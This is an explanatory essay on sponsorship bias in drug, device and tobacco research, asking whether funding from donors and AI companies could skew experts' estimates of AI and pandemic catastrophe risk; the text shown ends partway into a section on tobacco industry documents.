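# The Funding Effect in Biomedical and Policy Research, and Whether It Extends to Estimates of Catastrophic Risk

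## What the funding effect is and why it matters for estimates of catastrophe

The funding effect, also called sponsorship bias, is the tendency of studies to reach results or conclusions that suit their sponsor. Researchers know it best from medicine, where drug companies often pay for trials of their own drugs, but they have also found it in studies of tobacco and toxic chemicals. The evidence comes from meta-research, which uses other studies as its data. Researchers gather studies on similar questions, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group reached results a sponsor would have liked.

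A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI, a pandemic or another cause will kill a large share of humanity, end it or permanently disempower it. There is no trial behind such an estimate, which rests mostly on judgment. The people who produce these estimates live on salaries and grants like other researchers, and a fairly small group of donors, companies and governments supplies much of the money. If sponsorship can tilt the results of drug trials, which have control groups and regulators, it might well tilt catastrophe estimates too. But it might not, because it is much less obvious which estimate funders would prefer.

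### Where the idea came from

Suspicion of drug companies' evidence is old. The James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of fair tests of treatments, lists early work on sponsor bias in its *Additional Methods*, starting with a 1917 article on therapeutic evidence. The next entry is Hemminki's 1980 study of what drug companies submitted to licensing authorities. In 1986, Davidson sorted 107 controlled trials by whether they favoured a new or a traditional therapy and whether a drug manufacturer had supported them. Manufacturers had supported 33 of the 76 trials that favoured the new therapy and 4 of the 31 that favoured the traditional one.

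Studying the funding effect requires knowing who paid for the research, and for a long time journals did not ask. The *New England Journal of Medicine* began requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest in 1984, and the share of science and medical journals with such a rule rose from 16% to about 85% in surveys between 1997 and 2009 (Krimsky, 2010, *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*). Once most trial reports declared their funder, analysts could clearly separate them by funding source, and they have published hundreds of comparisons since the mid-1990s. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* likens this work to a medical study in which industry money is the treatment and the medical literature is the patient.

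Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, did much to spread the term "funding effect", which he used in the title of a law-journal paper, *The Funding Effect in Science and its Implications for the Judiciary* (2005). In 2010 he described the funding effect as commercial sponsorship influencing findings, a definition that includes the cause. In *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), he instead called it a symptom that several factors could produce, and warned social scientists against assuming that bias is always or typically the cause. The later usage is better because a funding effect is a pattern in a body of studies, and explaining that pattern takes separate evidence.

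The funding effect is also only a pattern across studies. In *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, Krimsky told a medical newsletter that it shows up "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale". Knowing that a company paid for a trial changes how likely the trial is to have reached a given conclusion, but does not establish that the trial is wrong. A conflict of interest, by contrast, is the situation of a person whose job is to judge a question honestly but who also stands to gain from a certain answer. Many people in that situation still judge honestly.

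### Results, conclusions and how money could reach them

Funding can influence a study's result, which is its numerical finding, or its conclusion, which is how the authors interpret that finding. Suppose a trial finds that a pill lowers blood pressure slightly and makes more patients dizzy. One author might conclude that the pill is effective and well tolerated, and another that the benefit is too small to justify the dizziness. If the manufacturer paid for the trial, the first conclusion is favourable, meaning that it suits the sponsor. Results and conclusions also differ in practice. *The reporting of funding in health policy and systems research* summarises a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, which found industry-sponsored studies 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to report favourable conclusions.

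Readers of drug trials can use this distinction to check a trial's conclusion against its numbers. Catastrophe estimates mostly don't allow that check, because when an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, that number is itself the conclusion.

In 1986, Davidson offered some guesses about how funding comes to be associated with favorable results. Companies may choose to run trials of drugs that are likely to work anyway, or investigators may fear losing their funding if they submit a disappointing study. The fear of losing funding is a case of influence, in which money changes what a given person concludes or reports. The choice of promising drugs belongs with selection, in which a funder picks people or methods that already lean its way and nobody changes their mind. The two can be distinguished by asking whether the researcher would say the same thing without the money. If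 so, the money did not influence them.

Selection can still change what people read. Suppose ten researchers split evenly on some question. A foundation agrees with one side and hires four of the five people on it, who stop teaching and write forty papers while the other six researchers write five in total. No one has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe, but the literature now leans heavily one way. Counting papers would mislead a reader about what the ten researchers think.

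Selection is also harder to object to. Krimsky thought that scientists need some passion for their hypotheses but don't need to own shares in the products they test. This distinction works well enough for drug trials, but less well for catastrophe estimates, because the people most convinced that AI is dangerous have often taken jobs studying it, and so have both the conviction and the salary.

Publication bias means that studies with welcome or striking results are more likely to be published. It can produce a funding effect even if every study is honest, because companies may not publish their failures. The usual defence is preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's design and the outcomes it will measure before the results are known, so that outsiders can notice what is missing. The allegiance effect is a form of influence in which an expert's judgment shifts toward the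 side that hired them, as when a court expert working for the prosecution comes to see the case a little more as the prosecution does.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Meta-researchers report the size of a funding effect in two ways, which can give very different figures for the same data. For example, 80 of 100 sponsored studies might be favourable, compared with 50 of 100 other studies.

The risk ratio divides one share by the other: 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. Sponsored studies come out favourable 1.6 times as often.

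The odds ratio divides odds instead of shares. The odds that a sponsored study is favourable are 80 to 20, or 4. The odds for the other group are 50 to 50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 4 / 1 = 4.

Neither number is wrong, but "four times the odds" is easily misread as "four times as likely", which is impossible here because four times 50% is 200%. The two ratios differ more when the outcome is common. If the figures were 8 of 100 and 5 of 100, the risk ratio would still be 1.6, but the odds ratio would be only about 1.65. Favourable results are usually common, so odds ratios in this literature tend to look dramatic. Among Davidson's trials, 33 of the 37 supported by manufacturers (89%) favoured the new therapy, compared with 43 of the other 70 (61%), giving a risk ratio of about 1.45 and an odds ratio of about 5.2.

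### Probabilities that nobody can score

A catastrophe estimate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen. An estimate of 10% means, roughly, that the person would be as willing to bet on the event as on drawing a red ball from a bag of 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Two well-informed people can give different estimates from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake.

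Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such numbers from experts. The organisers first specify what counts as a catastrophe, what causes it and by which year, so that everyone answers the same question. They recruit a panel and ask each member separately, so that the most vocal member does not determine the answer, and often request a low and a high value as well as a best guess. Then they commonly show the panel the spread of answers with the reasons behind them, let people revise, and combine the final numbers, often by taking the median. Some organisers also ask test questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. The procedure removes some kinds of noise, but it cannot supply evidence that the experts don't have, and somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert.

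Checking ordinary forecasts against outcomes can reveal bias. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Estimates of the chance that humanity will end can't be checked this way. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 0.99 on the first expert's estimate and 0.90 on the second's, so they would favour the first by a factor of only 1.1. A catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of ten, but there may be nobody left to compare the estimates.

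Past cases help only a little in estimating catastrophic risk. To get a base rate, forecasters choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which they calculate the rate. Pandemics have a history, but none has ended humanity, and past pandemics are weak evidence about engineered pathogens. For advanced AI, it is unclear what the reference class would be. The risk looks low if the class is new technologies in general and high if it is encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one.

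Near-term predictions about AI are easier to check, and people have checked some of them. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) or domain experts had predicted, though the domain experts had come closer. But this track record concerns the speed of AI progress, and someone who is right about the speed can still be badly wrong about the danger. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat this as a handicap of the whole field, because some of the harms it fears lie in the future and cannot be studied, so people working on them get little useful feedback on their strategies.

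### Who pays

The largest private funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion to come in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in part of 2026.

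The rest of the private money is more scattered. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, has figures only for AI safety. Many of these figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | What stands behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400M | $1bn |
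| Longview Philanthropy | donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

The compiler's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own, probably because the two define "AI safety" differently. Either way, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 funding that the bulletin covers, and its expected share for 2026 is a little over half.

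These sums cover whole fields. Most of the money goes to work such as technical research and training, and only some of it reaches people who produce forecasts. The clearest example is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the trajectory of AI. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million for it over three years, more than double the previous four years of support. The totals still matter for estimates of catastrophe because they determine how many people can make a living thinking about it.

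Governments and AI companies also provide money, sometimes to the same fund. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project has more than £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and also has support from Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI said that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Companies probably matter more as employers than as funders. According to Berger's letter, some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety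 work at a big AI company.

A drug company's interest in a study's results is obvious, but the interests of those who fund research on catastrophic risk are harder to identify. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals warns that advances in AI and biotechnology may increase existential risk, but its main donors also had money in the AI industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Future donors may have closer ties to the industry. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.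 Anthropic has since listed, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI.

So the same donor can believe that AI might kill everyone, pay people to study the possibility, and get richer when investors decide that AI is going well. Under those conditions, a funding effect could take three main forms. Money could bias catastrophe estimates upward, because researchers and organisations whose grants depend on a danger have reason to find it large. It could bias them downward, because AI companies and their shareholders have reason to play the danger down. Or funders could choose people who already believe in the danger, so that estimates line up with funding even though the money has changed nobody's mind.

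## Drug and device trials: what sponsorship changes and how

The best measurements of the funding effect come from drug trials, and two reviews have done most to establish its size. In *Pharmaceutical Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome and Quality*, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) searched for studies comparing company-funded drug research with research funded by others. They screened 3,351 titles and kept 30 studies. Sixteen dealt with clinical trials or with meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, and in 13 of the 16 the company-funded research favoured the company's product. They could calculate an odds ratio for 18 comparisons, 11 of trials and seven of studies of whether a drug is worth its price. The combined odds ratio was 4.05, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.98 to 5.51.

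Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), the source of the 27% and 34% figures above, is a broader review of 75 papers that covers medical devices as well as drugs. Its reviewers, including Lexchin and Bero, compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had any other sponsor, and reported risk ratios.

| What the reviewers compared | Papers | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
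|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy (how well the treatment works) | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, as one would expect if some authors described middling results too favorably. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. They had very little evidence on harms, and the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion either way. Lexchin and colleagues do list one striking comparison, of studies on whether newer contraceptive pills cause more blood clots than older ones. Eight of the nine studies without industry funding found a higher risk, and none of the four industry-funded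 studies did.

An odds ratio of 4.05 and a risk ratio of 1.27 differ mostly because odds ratios run well above risk ratios when the outcome is common. One of the studies behind the 4.05 covered 305 randomised trials in major journals. Outcomes were positive in 181 of the 209 trials with industry funding (87%) and in 62 of the 96 without it (65%), which gives an odds ratio of about 3.5 but a risk ratio of 1.34. If 65% of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 88% of sponsored ones are, or 1.36 times as many. So the two reviews roughly agree that sponsored studies are about 30% more likely to favour the sponsor's product.

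### Why quality checks did not explain the gap

Sponsored trials don't seem to be sloppier than others. Thirteen of the studies that Lexchin and colleagues gathered had compared the quality of methods, and none found company-funded research to be worse. Cochrane's reviewers compared trials on the standard risk-of-bias items, which cover random assignment, concealment of upcoming assignments from staff, blinding of patients and doctors, dropout, and complete reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (a risk ratio of 1.25), and the reviewers found no difference on the other items.

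All of these items concern how well a trial answers its designers' question, so a company can do well on every one and still get the answer it wants by choosing a convenient question. Lexchin and colleagues describe research, funded by the company that sold the antifungal drug fluconazole, that compared the drug with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly. Perfect randomisation would not fix that comparison. Reviewers also assess one available trial at a time, so they can't detect trials that the sponsor never published this way.

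Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain. Their data show that these assessments don't explain the gap between the results of industry-sponsored and other studies, but the gap may not be a bias, because it also has an innocent explanation.

### Do companies just back better drugs?

Davidson guessed that the funding effect arises because companies run trials of drugs that are likely to work anyway. This is plausible, because a company knows a lot about its drug before it pays for an expensive trial. The effect would then reflect which drugs companies choose to test, without misleading anyone.

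Lexchin and colleagues considered whether companies get more favorable results because they choose better drugs to test, and replied that researchers cannot predict trial results in advance. That reply seems weak, because a company doesn't have to predict any particular trial. It only has to pick drugs that are somewhat better, on average, than those a university or health ministry would test.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) offers a better test by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent the next decade and a half funding trials that compared it with its rival Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. If Effexor were simply the better drug, it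 should have won about as often regardless of who funded the trial.

Three trials prove very little, so she collected all she could from two large meta-analyses of antidepressants and antipsychotics, which included some unpublished trials. This gave her 586 double-blind randomised trials, and she based her main estimates on the 509 that were published. These contain 1,215 arms, or groups of patients who get the same treatment. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial, had ties to an author, or had put the data on its own website. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored arm, and nearly all of those came from governments or universities. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing one company's trials with another's.

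She measures the sponsorship effect by comparing a drug's advantage in trials where its maker was involved with its advantage in other trials. When the antidepressant paroxetine was tested against a placebo with its maker involved, 47% of patients on the drug and 31% on the placebo responded to treatment, a gap of 16 points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points, so the sponsorship effect for this pair is 14 points. She found a positive effect in 4 of the 5 combinations that compared a drug with a placebo, 18 of the 25 that compared two antidepressants, and 9 of the 12 that compared two antipsychotics.

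To combine all the pairs she estimated a regression, which in words is:

efficacy of an arm = constant + β × (1 if sponsored, 0 if not) + controls + a separate term for each drug in each pair + error

The separate terms let Effexor have one average level when the rival is Prozac and another when the rival is a placebo, so the estimate of β uses only differences among trials of the same pair. For antidepressants, efficacy is the share of patients whose score on a depression scale falls by at least half, usually after eight weeks. She measured it relative to the placebo arm, or to the weakest arm if there was no placebo, and expressed it in standard deviations so that antidepressants and antipsychotics could share a scale.

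β came out at 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The average arm had an advantage of 0.35, so sponsorship is worth about half of the advantage that a typical drug shows in a trial. A sponsored arm was also 10 percentage points more likely to do better than the others by a statistically significant margin, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best arm in its trial, on a base of 39%. Oostrom offers a rough idea of what this could mean for regulators. If reported efficacy drives approval and every drug lost 0.17 standard deviations, the approval rate among the 30 drugs in her sample would fall from 77% to 70%, or by two drugs.

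The most obvious objection is that sponsored trials come about four years earlier than the other trials in their pair. Regulators approve drugs that did well in early trials, some of them partly by luck, so later trials would look worse even if nobody had cheated. Controlling for the order of the trials within a pair lowered the estimate from 0.171 to 0.160. Controlling for the years since the drug's approval lowered it to 0.135, and using only trials published after approval gave 0.145. All of these estimates remain statistically significant, so luck before approval explains at most a modest part of the effect.

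She also dropped the arms that counted as sponsored only because of an author's conflict-of-interest statement, which gave an estimate of 0.147. Weighting each arm by its number of patients lowered the estimate more, to 0.100. That is still significant, but it suggests that the sponsorship effect is weaker in large trials, which count for most when analysts pool results.

The effect also varies by type of drug and rival. It was 0.215 for antidepressants and 0.092 for antipsychotics, a much smaller sample for which she could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was 39% of the average advantage when she compared company trials with government or academic ones, and 83% when she compared only companies with each other. Incentives could explain this difference, because an academic group usually has no favourite, while rival companies each favour their own drug. The effect was also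 larger for drugs that were early in their class and for drugs with more prescriptions. She notes that the link with prescriptions is ambiguous, since exaggerated results could have increased sales.

Companies do back better drugs, as Oostrom finds in her own data, but this innocent reason can't explain the differences that remain when the drugs are the same.

### Where a sponsor can act on a study

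A sponsor can affect what doctors read at several stages. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the latest edition of the main checklist for reporting randomised trials, recommends that authors describe the funder's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. The choice of question and comparator comes earlier. The table lists the channels of influence and whether a standard risk-of-bias assessment covers them.

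| Channel | What a sponsor can do | Covered by a standard assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fund only the drugs and patients for which a good result is likely | No |
| Comparator | Test against a placebo, a weak rival or a rival at the wrong dose | No |
| Design and conduct | Stop the trial at a good moment, interfere with enrolment, choose a flattering outcome | Partly: randomisation, blinding and dropouts |
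| Analysis | Choose the statistics or the outcomes that came out well | Partly: selective reporting of outcomes |
| Publication | Leave disappointing trials unpublished | No |
| Wording | Write a conclusion that is stronger than the numbers | No |

The choice of question can matter even when a company is testing somebody else's product. Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that an independent 1996 meta-analysis had found effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial in major depression and concluded that the herb did not work. Critics pointed out that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it helped such people. The two findings could both be correct, but a hurried reader of the trial would conclude that St John's wort is useless.

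The evidence that sponsors choose weaker comparators is fairly strong. Lexchin and colleagues report that 60% of company-sponsored trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, compared the new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, against 21% of publicly funded trials. They also cite work on anti-inflammatory drugs in which the two drugs' doses sometimes differed, and in most of those cases the sponsor's drug had the higher dose. Oostrom confirms that sponsored trials use weaker competitors, but her main estimate compares only identical pairs of drugs, so it excludes any advantage from choosing a weaker competitor. Someone who reads the literature without matching pairs faces that advantage on top of the 0.17.

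She found little evidence that trial design, the channel most people suspect, explains the sponsorship effect. Within a pair, sponsored and other trials were similar in size, length, dose, severity of illness, dropouts and share of women, though sponsored trials had slightly older patients. Controlling for all these features reduced the estimate only from 0.171 to 0.163, and comparing only trials with the same dose and similar patients gave estimates between 0.16 and 0.19. She then predicted how effective each drug would look from the features of its trial, to test whether sponsors had chosen features that suited their drugs. This explained 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still play a sizeable role. She also had no information on how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the pills.

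We can learn almost nothing about the effect of analysis from her data, because she used the same standard outcome for every trial, so nobody could choose a favourable one. She lists data manipulation among the possible explanations for the remaining effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides some evidence on analysis from 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 93% of the trials where only industry employees analysed the data and in 87% of the rest. With this many trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

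### The missing trials

Oostrom finds that most of the effect arises at publication. Lexchin and colleagues had earlier identified two studies in which company-funded research was less likely to be published than other research. In one of them, 65% of drug-company studies were published, against 90.5% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But neither study had examined whether the unpublished trials had disappointing results, so companies might have been equally slow to publish all their trials, whatever the results.

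She could check this because her sources included 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, each additional standard deviation of relative efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among other arms, the increase was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies therefore seem more likely to publish when their drug does well, a pattern that is weak or absent among other researchers.

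How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on how many trials are missing and what they would have shown. Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the published ones lowers the sponsorship effect by 20%. To estimate how many other trials she had not seen, she looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% of them had results in her sample, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one she could observe. If each of the 77 represents four unpublished trials, the effect falls by about 50%. If three others are missing for every trial in the sample, published or not, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%.

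Her conclusion that publication bias explains most of the effect rests on that last step, which counts each of 77 trials 19 times. The step also applies a ratio from 2006–2010 to trials from the 1980s and 1990s, when registration barely existed. And it assumes that trials nobody has found resemble the unpublished trials that somebody did find, though some of the missing trials may have stopped early for reasons unrelated to the drug. She calls it a back-of-the-envelope exercise and warns that the standard errors are large. A fair summary is that publication bias explains between a fifth and nine-tenths of the effect. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, since it assumes that no other trials are missing.

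If publication bias is the main channel, decisions about which reports to send to journals skewed the published results. This is closer to selection than to influence, but because it selects results, it misleads readers as badly as a falsified number would.

### Wording

Even a published trial with honestly reported results can have a conclusion more favorable than those results justify. The main evidence is the Cochrane ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) examines the conclusions of 82 industry-funded trials of antibody drugs, more than half of them for cancer. Only 11 of the conclusions acknowledged any uncertainty. A need for further studies was mentioned in 26% of the conclusions where the sponsor held the rights to the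 data and to publication, compared with 68% where it did not.

That difference is large and statistically clear. Conclusions were also more often favourable when the sponsor held the rights (81% against 64%), but this could be chance. The study has no comparison group without industry funding, so it can't show that industry authors are more confident than others. It does suggest that manuscripts tend to be more confident when the sponsor controls them. Oostrom's data can't be used to test this, because she took only the numbers from each trial, not what the authors wrote about them.

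### What changed after preregistration

Lexchin and colleagues called the prospective registration of all trials the only way to prevent publication bias, and complained that nobody had implemented the idea since it was first proposed in 1986. The main medical journals adopted it two years later, through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Its members would publish trials that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Older trials had to be registered by September of that year.

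In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.221 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones, a statistically significant fall. The effect was 0.190 among unregistered trials and zero among registered ones. However, this difference is significant only at the 10% level, and only 12% of her sample had a registration number.

These figures are encouraging, but it isn't clear that preregistration caused the improvement. A 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, and journals and companies were becoming more open about their data at the same time. Oostrom says she can't separate these influences. Her own results may also reflect another one. If the sponsorship effect is larger for the first drugs in a class, it would shrink as companies moved on to later ones, even without preregistration.

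It is also unclear why registration had such a large effect. Registration doesn't tell outsiders what a trial found, and she estimates that only about a quarter of registered trials report results. If unreported trials cause the funding effect, registration should have done less, since most trials still go unreported. Companies may have become more careful once anybody could see which trials were missing, or the trials that still go unreported may no longer be the embarrassing ones. Her data don't settle the question. The registration rule also came too late for most antidepressants and antipsychotics now in use, which were approved based on older trials.

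### Newer trials, and what is still confounded

The most cited trials of 2019 to 2022 came after all of this, and their results still mostly favoured sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15. The mixed group also had industry money, so the comparison probably understates the gap between industry-funded trials and trials without it. But doctors cite trials of successful drugs more than trials of failures, which would raise both percentages.

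Some studies find no significant funding effect. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 178 hand surgery trials from 2013 to 2023 and reported no significant association between funding and favourable results. The main outcome was favourable in 15 of the 32 industry-funded trials (47%) and 38 of the 102 unfunded ones (37%), a risk ratio of 1.26. Conclusions were favourable in 66% and 49% of trials respectively, a risk ratio of 1.34. Cochrane found almost exactly the same ratios across medicine as a whole. With only 32 industry trials, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of 1.26 runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. The study is therefore weak evidence for an effect of the usual size, though it is also compatible with no effect or a much larger one.

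The same thing happened earlier, when Lexchin and colleagues listed a study of trials in five leading journals as finding no difference by funding. In that study, 30 of the 44 trials with only industry money favored the new product, compared with 15 of the 28 with only non-profit money, a ratio of 1.27 between the two rates. A group of 109 HIV trials is a better candidate for a real exception. The trials in which industry managed the data were no more likely than the others to have significant results. This may be because the National Institutes of Health monitored the trials, but industry managed the data in only 11 of them.

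The meta-research itself could also be biased. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn that studies of commercial funding often carry a risk of confounding and reporting bias. Lundh also led the 2017 Cochrane review, so the warning does not come from industry. Studies that find a funding effect are easier to publish than those that find none, and some of the 30% could come from that. Nejstgaard and colleagues combine the original datasets of many earlier studies so that they can adjust consistently for differences between trials.

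Oostrom's design removes the largest confounder, the choice of drug, but sponsors were not randomly assigned to trials. An independent group may test Effexor against Prozac because it doubts the published claims, and may run the trial in a population where Effexor does worse. The trials in her Effexor example took place in settings as different as outpatient clinics in Portugal and hospitals in France. Her estimates also depend on drug pairs that more than one party has tested, which are mostly older drugs with generic competitors.

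It is also unclear how far her figure applies beyond psychiatry. She points out that it is hard to predict which patients will respond to an antidepressant, so a company has less chance to design a trial around them, and sponsorship might matter more for other drugs. But psychiatrists score depression by observing patients, which leaves more room for judgment than a laboratory test, and that would make sponsorship matter less elsewhere.

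## Tobacco and food: reviews and studies of harm

A drug company has to show that its product works, while a company that sells cigarettes, soft drinks or meat has the easier task of avoiding a finding that its product harms people. A favourable conclusion in this research is therefore one of no risk, or no proven risk. Small samples, crude measurements and short follow-up all make a real harm harder to detect, so a weak study can suit a company whose product is under suspicion. An author's honest judgement that the evidence is inconclusive can also suit the company.

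### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%). These counts come from a BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), which also reports that three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

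The researchers then tested whether something other than the industry tie could explain the pattern. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, lists everything they put into the regression:

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio for concluding "not harmful" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry tie | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 |
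| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| About lung cancer rather than other illnesses | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| About heart disease rather than other illnesses | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Only the industry tie was statistically significant. The other intervals are wide, and the one for quality is so wide that the data provide almost no evidence about whether better reviews reached different conclusions. It is therefore safer to conclude that the industry tie still mattered after the researchers controlled for quality than that quality didn't matter.

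The American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease funded Bero's work, and both would have welcomed this result. But the gap between 94% and 13% is so large that it would remain even if the coding were considerably biased.

### One literature, two readings

Reviews are useful here because reviewers don't run experiments. Anyone who reviewed passive smoking in a given year could read the same published studies, so a badly designed or missing study would have misled all the reviewers about equally. If their conclusions differed by affiliation, the difference must have come from which studies they chose and how they interpreted them. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe are in a similar position, since they mostly interpret evidence that others can also read.

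The statistician P. N. Lee and his co-authors pooled all the published studies and calculated that passive smoking raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30%. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, hardly disagreed, putting the increase at between 20% and 50%. But they pointed out that the studies could be biased in either direction, whereas Lee's team had mentioned only biases that would exaggerate the risk. Someone who considers only those biases can accept 30% as the pooled result and still doubt that passive smoking is harmful at all.

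Lee later wrote a book on the subject. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, objected that the book did not disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry, and noted that Lee had been arguing for many years that there was no hazard. The industry may have influenced Lee's views, or it may have chosen him because he already held them.

The tobacco industry attributed the divergence to publication bias, which it said had kept studies that found no harm out of independent reviews. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking did report non-significant findings, though these took about two years longer to appear. Her evidence doesn't show that, since other null results may have gone unpublished. But the industry's argument still fails, because missing studies would have misled reviewers with and without industry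 ties, and so can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

Comparing reviews doesn't perfectly isolate differences in interpretation, because very few of the 106 were systematic and reviewers could choose which studies to cite. A sponsor can also pay for more reviews. The tobacco industry or its affiliates sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. Reviews made up 41% of the symposium articles, against 10% of a random sample of journal articles on the subject. The symposium articles were also more likely to agree with the industry that passive smoking is not harmful (46% against 20%) and to have an author with industry ties (35% against 6%). Barnes and Bero suspected that the industry was trying to flood the literature with reviews.

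### What the tobacco companies wrote in private

Most evidence on funding effects leaves readers to guess at the sponsor's motives, but lawsuits and whistleblowers have made public millions of the tobacco industry's internal documents, many after a 1998 settlement with 46 American states. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a paper on tobacco companies at scientific events, the documents revealed that the industry knew the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke.

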